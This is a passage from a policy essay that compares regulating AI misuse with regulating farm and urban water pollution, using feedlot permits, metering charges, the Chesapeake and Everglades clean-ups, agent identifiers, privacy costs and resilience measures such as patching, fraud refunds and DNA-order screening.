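None of these schemes collects money from the swindler at home. A levy based on sales also misses a developer that gives away an unsafe model and has no sales, yet it charges a careful company with many customers. The government could charge companies less if their safeguards pass outside tests, but it would still need another way to charge developers without sales.

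Ramakrishnan also questions why a compensation scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI. A fake nude made with an ordinary image editor hurts its victim as much as one made with a model. A fund for all victims of fake intimate images would spare them from proving how someone made the picture. It would still have to guard against people who fake their own pictures to claim money. The Motor Insurers' Bureau handles a similar risk of fraud by investigating claims. An image fund could require a police report and cover counselling and removal costs before paying any cash.

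## Can deployers be brought into monitoring?

A nonpoint source can become a point source if measuring it gets cheap enough, or if lawmakers decide to regulate it as one. US law reclassified large feedlots and city storm drains this way. A similar change could extend monitoring to companies that run open-weight models for many customers, but people who misuse a model at home have little reason to accept being monitored.

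### How feedlots and storm drains became point sources

Congress listed concentrated animal feeding operations as point sources in 1972, and EPA defined the term in 1976, according to EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual for CAFOs* (2015). The definition starts from the number of animals, which an inspector can count more easily than the manure that reaches a stream. The current federal rule, eCFR's *Concentrated animal feeding operations*, treats dairies as follows:

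- A dairy with 700 or more cows counts automatically.
- A dairy with 200 to 699 cows counts if its waste reaches water through a ditch or similar device, or if a stream crosses the site and touches the animals.
- A smaller dairy counts only if its waste reaches water in one of those ways and an official has inspected the site and found that it pollutes significantly.

Owners can't avoid the threshold by dividing a herd between neighbouring sites, because the rule counts sites with the same owner as one if they adjoin or share a waste system.

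Most feedlots still have no federal permit. EPA's *NPDES CAFO Permitting Status Report* (2025) lists 21,279 large and medium feedlots and 6,772 permits, or about 32%. Kansas had permits for all 429 of its feedlots, and Iowa for 162 of 3,938. A feedlot needs a permit only if it discharges waste into water, so some of those without permits may not need one. EPA used to require feedlots to apply if they planned to discharge, but a federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 2011, according to DTN's *Ninth Circuit Ends CAFO Regs Lawsuit* (2025). Farm groups argue that feedlots without permits are still barred from discharging waste, though this is hard to check at unmonitored sites.

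Even a permit may not require a polluter to measure its discharges. A federal appeals court sent back EPA's permit for Idaho feedlots because it didn't require monitoring for underground leaks, according to ELR's *Food & Water Watch v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021). Without such monitoring, EPA couldn't tell whether feedlots were obeying the ban on discharges.

Rain from thousands of roofs and streets is as hard to trace as runoff from fields, but a city's drains collect it in pipes that one public body owns. EPA can therefore regulate the city and leave it to deal with its residents. Rules from 1990 and 1999 require cities to get permits and run programmes to keep pollutants out of the drains. The rules now cover about 7,550 drainage systems, according to EPA's *Stormwater Discharges from Municipal Sources*.

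Cheaper monitoring technology can also turn a nonpoint source into a point source. *Regulating pollution with endogenous monitoring* (Millock, Sunding and Zilberman, 2002) showed that whether a source counts as point or nonpoint depends on the cost of monitoring it, the damage it does, and how monitoring affects its profits. Suppose a field does $2,000 of damage a year, and a farmer who had to pay for the damage would prevent half of it at almost no cost. Monitoring would prevent $1,000 of damage a year, so a sensor that costs $500 a year is worth installing, but a meter that costs $5,000 a year isn't.

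### Letting polluters choose a meter

A regulator can use charges to encourage polluters to accept monitoring without requiring it. Xepapadeas (1995), in *Observability and Choice of Instrument Mix in the Control of Externalities*, proposed combining a charge on total pollution with individual charges for firms that reveal their own emissions. Millock and colleagues similarly proposed a tax that depends on whether a polluter has installed a monitoring device.

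Suppose every source pays a default charge of 50 a year unless it accepts a meter. A metered source pays 10 a year for the meter, plus the amount of harm it actually does. A source that does 5 of harm would accept the meter and pay 15, while one that does 70 would keep the default charge because it would pay 80 with a meter. Sources that do less than 40 of harm pay less with a meter, and at exactly 40 both options cost 50.

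Refusal is therefore evidence that a source does more harm than average. If harm is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the sources that refuse do between 40 and 100, or 70 on average, but pay only 50. The regulator could raise the default charge to 70, and sources with harm below 60 would then accept meters. The remaining sources would average 80, which would justify another increase. The process stops at a default charge of 90, when only sources with harm above 80 refuse and their average harm is also 90.

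The offer also attracts polluters who can cut their harm cheaply. A source that does 60 of harm might be able to cut it to 20 by spending 15. With a meter, it would pay 10 for the meter, 15 for the reduction and 20 for the remaining harm. The total of 45 is less than the default charge of 50. But a source that does 5 of harm and can't reduce it will also install a meter, because doing so saves it 35. The 10 spent on that meter doesn't reduce any harm, which is a reason to exempt very small sources.

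Default charges based on rough estimates already exist. *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions* (Montero, 2005) describes a market for air pollution permits in Santiago, Chile, covering about 600 sources such as factory boilers. The regulator can't observe how much each source emits in a year, so it assumes that each runs at full capacity. A boiler that runs half the time therefore needs permits for twice what it emits, and its owner would gain from a cheap and trusted meter.

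All this depends on collecting the default charge. Even a harmless source won't pay 10 for a meter unless it has more than a 20% chance of having to pay the default charge of 50.

Polluters can also deceive inspectors. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) discusses firms that spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, for example by setting up a clean but useless part of a plant to show inspectors. A swindler could do this much more cheaply by registering a harmless AI model and running a different one on a second computer.

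### Voluntary programmes around the Chesapeake Bay

Most American runoff programmes have no default charge and instead pay farmers part of the cost of best management practices. The largest test is the Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast. In 2010 the EPA set pollution limits for the six states and Washington, D.C., whose rivers drain into the bay. These jurisdictions were supposed to have all the measures needed to meet the limits in place by 2025. The Chesapeake Bay Program reports the results in *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*.

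| Pounds a year entering the Bay | 2009 | 2025 | Goal | Share of planned cut achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen (millions) | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
| Phosphorus (millions) | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment (billions) | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

States have missed all three deadlines so far for meeting key Chesapeake Bay pollution goals, according to SEJ's *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026). The states will keep working towards the same targets until 2030, then have until 2040 to meet revised ones.

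Upgrades to sewage treatment plants, which are point sources, produced 64% of the nitrogen reduction. The Chesapeake Bay Program's Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee estimated in *Achieving Water Quality Goals in the Chesapeake Bay* (2023) that a decade of work on nonpoint sources had cut nitrogen by only 3 million pounds a year, when tens of millions were needed. Subsidies had persuaded farmers to adopt practices that also benefited them, such as improving the soil, but hadn't paid enough for the practices that would cut pollution most. The region also imported more feed for its growing numbers of livestock, and the nutrients in that feed offset part of the gain.

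The figures in the table come from a computer model that assigns each practice an expected reduction. The committee found that phosphorus in the rivers had hardly fallen, even though the model showed that the target was almost met. Delay may explain part of the gap. *The nonpoint source challenge* notes that nutrients already in the ground can hide the effect of later improvements. But the committee also suspected that the model overestimated what some practices achieve, and it criticised managers for counting practices instead of checking results.

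Voluntary programmes have done better recently. Nonpoint sources accounted for the largest nitrogen and phosphorus reductions between 2020 and 2025. Farms provided 76% of the nitrogen reduction from 2023 to 2024, according to Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *2025 Pollution Deadline* (2025). Even so, the committee doubted that more money for existing programmes would be enough. It recommended paying farmers for measured results, concentrating on the worst areas, and adding some requirements.

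A subsidy for AI safety would probably face the same problem. If a government paid half the cost of testing, a law firm would gladly test whether its model invents citations, because it loses clients over such mistakes. It would have less reason to test whether a stranger could misuse the model. A government that counted completed tests could also report success while harm stayed the same.

### What exists for AI

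Several measures could make AI deployments easier to monitor. Some are already law, but mainly for companies.

| Measure | Example | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | China makes many public chatbot services file with its internet regulator | In force |
| Registration | The EU will list "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in a database | Adopted, but postponed to December 2027 for most systems |
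| Logging | Organisations that use high-risk systems in the EU must keep the systems' logs for at least six months | Adopted, with the same delay |
| Customer checks | OpenAI asks organisations to verify their identity before using some of its models | Company policy |
| Agent identifiers | Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, can check the digital signatures of AI agents that visit them | Early commercial use |
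| Legal protection | Texas gives companies a defence if they find a violation through their own testing | In force |
| Insurance | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties cover for AI agents to an audit | Early commercial use |

None of these measures identifies a person who runs an open-weight model at home for private use, and identity checks by cloud firms would not either.

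Agent identifiers are the closest equivalent to a city's storm drains, because they work where many agents' activities pass through one place. An agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them. The agent signs each request to a website with the other key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. If the agent places fraudulent orders, the website can block every request signed with that key and complain to the operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that identifiers could also carry information such as an agent's safety certificates and past incidents.

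An identifier can also replace the default charge that nobody can collect. A bank could refuse to let unsigned agents move money, or make their users confirm each payment by phone. Either rule would burden anonymous deployers without the bank having to find out who they were. This works only where a service can refuse the agent. A person who receives a scam letter or finds a deepfake of themselves has no signature to check.

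### Who would join, and who wouldn't

Careful deployers are the most likely to volunteer for monitoring. Suppose 10,000 careful deployers each cause 1 unit of harm and ten swindlers each cause 1,000, for a total of 20,000. A scheme that offers cheaper insurance attracts 80% of the careful deployers and none of the swindlers. If monitoring halves the members' harm, the scheme's records would show a 50% fall, but total harm would fall by only 4,000 units, or 20%.

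Such a scheme could still help reduce the harm that careless people cause, and its logs could help investigators rule out members after an incident. But it would be a mistake to treat everyone outside it as a suspect. Suppose 100,000 people run models at home and 20 of them are criminals. If 90% of the others register and none of the criminals do, about 10,000 people remain unregistered. An unregistered person is then ten times as likely to be a criminal as a random home user, but the chance is still only 1 in 500.

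Swindlers may also join if membership brings trust. Many phishing sites have the security certificates that browsers check, because a certificate proves who controls a web address, not whether the owner is honest. An agent identifier would have the same weakness if a blocked operator could get a new one for free. Requiring a deposit would help but would also exclude some hobbyists.

### The value of not being watched

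People have good reasons to run a model where nobody can see what they ask. A patient may want to understand a diagnosis before telling family, and a journalist may need to search leaked documents without exposing the source. In a country that punishes homosexuality or dissent, a log of someone's questions could put them in prison. Monitoring these uses would do harm even if no official misused the records, because people avoid sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell sharply after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance.

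Privacy can also lead a regulator to misread a refusal. In the metering example, a person who does no harm but values privacy at 45 a year would keep the default charge of 50, because the meter would mean paying 10 and losing privacy worth 45, a total of 55. The regulator would wrongly conclude that they did at least 40 of harm. If it then raised the default charge to 90, this person would have to give up their privacy or pay for damage they hadn't done.

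Better log design can reduce the loss of privacy. The deployer could keep the logs and hand them over only under a court order. For an agent, the log could record actions such as payments and sent messages, and leave out the user's conversations with the model. But anyone who fully controls a computer can edit its logs, so these logs are mainly useful when the deployer is a firm that an auditor can visit and that would face penalties for falsifying them.

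### Where thresholds might go

As under the feedlot rule, officials could regulate AI deployments by features they can check without reading anyone's prompts. The tiers below are inferred from that rule, and the user numbers are illustrative.

| Deployment | Possible duties |
| --- | --- |
| A service with more than 100,000 users a month, or any deployment of a model that can break into well-defended networks unaided | Register, check customers' identities, keep logs |
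| A smaller organisation whose agents can spend money or contact strangers without human approval | Give each agent an identifier, keep logs of its actions |
| Private use, or use inside one organisation with a person checking the results | None, unless an investigator has evidence of serious harm |

In the middle tier, an agent's connection to outside services is like the ditch that carries a medium-sized dairy's waste to a stream. The tiers would also need a rule to prevent a company from staying below the threshold by dividing its customers among ten websites that share one payment account.

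A rough calculation supports treating the tiers differently. Suppose a deployment of a highly capable model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leading to an attack that costs $11 million. If monitoring would halve that chance, it is worth up to $5,500 a year for each deployment. If a small model run at home has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being used for a $10,000 fraud, halving that chance is worth 5 cents.

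For now, a capability threshold for monitoring would affect few private individuals, because the most capable open models need a rack of specialised hardware. If a model that could attack well-defended networks ran on an ordinary laptop, the same threshold would bring monitoring into millions of homes and still miss anyone who kept a copy offline.

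## When is it better to protect those who would be harmed?

A town downstream of a thousand farms can wait for the farmers to reduce their runoff, or it can install a filter at its waterworks. Florida has tried both on a large scale, making farmers pollute less and building marshes to clean the water that leaves their land. For AI, protection means repairing software, checking payments and DNA orders, and helping victims quickly. None of this requires finding private deployments, but few of these defences have a track record against AI harms.

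### Cleaning the water below the farms

Florida has built 64,000 acres of shallow marsh between the Everglades and the farms south of Lake Okeechobee. Pumps and canals send runoff through beds of cattail and then through underwater plants. The plants take up phosphorus, which ends up buried in the soil when they die. The South Florida Water Management District's *South Florida Environmental Report 2026* (2026) reports that the marshes caught 188 tonnes of phosphorus in water year 2025, 81% of what entered them, and 3,721 tonnes over 31 years. More than 98% of the protected Everglades met the state's phosphorus standard of 10 parts per billion in 2025.

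Florida spent $2 billion on marshes, reservoirs and canals after a 1992 legal settlement and agreed in 2012 to spend another $880 million, according to The Florida Trib's *Florida on track to flunk Everglades pollution rules* (2026). Together, these sums come to about $770 for each kilogram of phosphorus caught so far, before running costs. Changes on the farms have done at least as much. According to an undated infographic from the South Florida Water Management District, they had kept out 3,058 tonnes, while the marshes had caught 2,329 tonnes by then.

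The last traces of phosphorus cost the most to remove. In *Economic Analysis of Water Treatments for Phosphorus Removal in Florida*, Sano, Hodges and Degner estimated costs over 50 years in 2003 dollars. A marsh and reservoir that cleaned water from 540 ppb to 40 ppb would cost $77 per kilogram removed. Marshes that had to clean water from roughly 40 to 180 ppb down to 10 ppb would cost between $268 and $1,346 per kilogram. The sites differ in other ways, but an acre of marsh generally catches less phosphorus when the water contains less.

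### Why most of the marshes missed their limits

Under court-ordered limits, the water leaving each of the five marshes can't average more than 19 ppb in any year, or more than 13 ppb in more than three years out of five. The original deadline was 2006, but Aiken (2026) reports that the limits took effect only in May 2026, after three extensions. Only one marsh met both limits between 2021 and 2025, according to *2026 Update on Everglades Water Quality and STA Performance* (Van Lent and Latzman, 2026), a report for the campaign group Friends of the Everglades. In the year to April 2026, four marshes stayed within 19 ppb but only one stayed within 13 ppb, according to the South Florida Water Management District's *Everglades STA Performance Updates* (2026). No marsh has yet broken the limits in law, because the first year they cover ends in April 2027.

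The main difficulty is that the marshes remove about the same share of the phosphorus however much enters. The water flowing in contains 122 to 235 ppb of phosphorus. If a marsh removes 80% and as much water leaves as enters, the water flowing out contains 24 to 47 ppb. To leave at 13 ppb, it would have to enter at 65 ppb. The Everglades farms have done far better than their group target requires, but The Florida Trib cites a 2025 study that identified 55 high-risk farms, with concentrations of up to 269 ppb.

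Weather adds to the problem. The marsh that exceeded 19 ppb in the latest year had dried out before a large storm, then released high levels of phosphorus for 11 days. A basin that could have held back the storm water wasn't ready. The most successful marsh already has one upstream.

Florida could enlarge the marshes, but it would have to buy farmland, which cost it about $7,200 an acre in 2010. It could also make the 55 farms pollute less, so that the existing marshes would be enough. Any defence that stops a fixed share of harm also lets more through as the total grows. A filter that blocks 80% of scam messages lets through 200,000 out of a million. If AI raises the number sent to ten million, the filter lets through two million.

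### A simple cost rule

Let *H* be the harm without any policy. Protection costs *P* and prevents a share *p* of the harm, while control at the source costs *S* and prevents a share *s*. Protection is the better choice when

*P* + (1 − *p*)*H* < *S* + (1 − *s*)*H*

Protecting those who would be harmed can be compared with controlling the sources by adding the cost of each policy to the harm that remains under it. In an invented example, runoff does $3 million of damage a year to each town on a river. A filter costs a town $2 million a year and prevents 90% of the damage to that town. Measures on all the farms cost a total of $5 million a year and prevent 60% of the damage to every town.

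| Total cost, in millions of dollars a year | No policy | Filters | Farm measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One town | 3 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Ten towns | 30 | 23 | 17 |

A single town is better off buying a filter. Each additional town would need its own filter, while the farm measures cost the same however many towns benefit, so the farm measures become cheaper once there are five towns. If a filter prevented only 30% of the damage, a single town would be better off without one.

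The case for control at the source is stronger when nobody can repair the damage. Phosphorus stays in the soil of the Everglades and can return to the water later, so a marsh that fails for one year may cause harm for many years.

For open-weight models that people have already downloaded, *s* is close to zero, because no regulator can recall the copies. Even a mediocre defence may then be the better choice. A defence against fraud or hacking also works against criminals who use closed models or no AI at all, so it prevents harm that controls on open models could not.

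### The argument for resilience

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this approach adaptation, which means reducing harm while taking as given what AI can do and who has it. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a company whose staff might be tricked by email into revealing passwords can practise avoidance by making their contact details harder to find. Defence makes the attempt fail, for example by requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a theft, for example through false documents planted beforehand among the real ones.

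The rows on network attacks and faked election media below draw on their examples, and the others are inferences.

| Harm | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Software repairs, AI-assisted defence | Backup systems, rapid repair |
| Bulk fraud | Identity checks on new bank accounts | Warnings and delays for unusual payments | Refunds |
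| Biological weapon | Screening of DNA orders | Disease monitoring, protective equipment | Treatments |
| Faked election media | Criminal penalties | Labels and records of origin | Investigation, or a new vote in extreme cases |
| Sexual deepfakes | Criminal penalties | Blocking known images at upload | Removal, counselling |

Bernardi and colleagues, like Kembery, expect cheaper training to weaken controls on models. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule aimed at a fixed level of ability would therefore cover more and more small developers, and might one day extend to individuals.

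Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the same fall in cost. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widely available, and like AISI she treats it as time to prepare. She supports modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer, but she thinks that trying to permanently stop the spread of these abilities would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail.

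In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that restricting models is brittle because it relies on a single barrier that one technical advance could break by making training cheaper.

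### How well the defences work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests or research on crime in general, so we know more about what the defences can do than about how much AI harm they prevent.

Patching software fits the cost rule well, because one repair protects every computer that installs it, whoever the attacker is. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years. Defenders benefited because they could use these tools too and knew their own systems better than attackers did. AI can now also write the repairs. In an August 2025 contest held by DARPA, the US military research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

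Getting people to install fixes is harder. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws it tracked in devices such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so an organisation that takes 32 days finishes well within that gap. Fixing known flaws is also not enough against the best models, which broke into AISI's well-protected network. However, that test doesn't show whether AI-assisted monitoring would have stopped them.

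A bank can spot a suspicious payment without knowing who or what wrote the scam letter. Since October 2024, UK rules have required payment firms to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives both a reason to stop the payment. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, reported 20% fewer such frauds in 2024 than in 2023, but only 2% less money lost. The refund rule covered just the last three months of 2024, so it can't explain most of the fall. Stricter checks also delay honest payments, and scammers can ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency instead.

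A novice with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, and relatively few companies make DNA to order. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that suppliers' screening software might miss them. After an update, the software caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. But screening protects the public only if nearly every supplier does it well, because a dangerous buyer needs only one careless supplier. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Since a single failure could do irreparable damage, screening can't replace tests and filtering before a model's release.

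Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed people news headlines and labelled some as AI-generated. The label made people trust headlines less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A label on AI media is therefore a poor guide to what is true. Someone who runs an open model can also leave the label off. Labels are more useful when a platform acts on them, as Deezer does by keeping AI music out of its recommendations.

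**Removing deepfakes.** Researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as intimate images shared without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. Copyright law gave X a strong reason to act, while the other reports relied on X's own policy. The experiment predates the US law that requires removal within 48 hours, and it suggests that a legal duty to remove these images could make a large difference.

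Even when an image is removed quickly, people have already seen it, and private copies may survive. Under the cost rule, it is therefore better to act against nudification apps and the hosts of deepfake models, with removal as a backup. The same applies to synthetic child abuse imagery, because no downstream measure can undo the harm to a child whose likeness an offender has used.

### When attackers adapt faster

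Toner concedes that very fast progress might leave too little time to prepare, especially if several threats arrived at once. New techniques could also greatly improve the hacking ability of models people already have, leaving hardly any time to prepare.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. That gives people time to adjust to changes at work, but it also slows defence. A hospital has to find money, test repairs and retrain staff, while an attacker can start using a new model at once. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this difference and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

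Suppose a hospital needs nine months to secure its network, and an open model can attack it six months after a closed model first could. Delaying the open model's release by three months would give the hospital enough time, but only if it started work as soon as the closed model could attack it. The hospital therefore needs both control at the source and protection, as the Everglades does.

Governments have also been slow to pay for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that restrictions on AI companies look easier because a president can impose them alone, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. It is also hard to tell how prepared a country is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure this, starting by defining the outcome a government wants to protect.

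### Who should pay for protection

The cheapest defence may depend on people who did nothing wrong. A deepfake victim often has to find the images, report them to each site and check whether they come back. Following advice to keep photographs off the internet burdens her even more, because she gives up part of ordinary life to guard against someone else's crime. *P* should include these burdens, although a government that counts only its own spending will miss them.

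Shared services can make protection more affordable. A second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of the fight against child abuse imagery, where shared infrastructure has lowered each company's costs. A national service could likewise test the networks of small hospitals that can't afford their own security teams.

Under the "polluter pays" principle, those who cause harm should pay to prevent it. Florida's voters added this principle to the state constitution in 1996, but legislators have been reluctant to enforce it. A study for the Everglades Foundation, a conservation group, found that agriculture caused 76% of the phosphorus pollution and paid 24% of the cost of dealing with it (Mother Jones, 2012). State records cited by Governing put the farms' share of the phosphorus at 62% and show that special taxes on farmers had paid 12% of the $2 billion clean-up.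 The Florida Farm Bureau says farmers have invested more than $500 million, including work on their own land. At the current $25 an acre, the farm tax raises about $12 million a year and would take more than two centuries to cover the $2.88 billion.

The party that installs a defence needn't be the one that pays for it. A town can build the filter and bill the farmers. With AI, nobody can bill an anonymous swindler, and the UK's refund rule instead charges payment firms, which can stop fraud even though they didn't commit it. These firms will probably pass some of the cost on to all their customers.

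Developers of base models are easier to find. A levy on them could pay for hospital security, but it would miss developers without sales, as would a levy-funded compensation scheme. If taxpayers cover everything, a developer saves nothing by releasing a model more carefully. Charging a lower levy to developers that give hospitals and software makers early access to new models would reward them for helping these organizations prepare.
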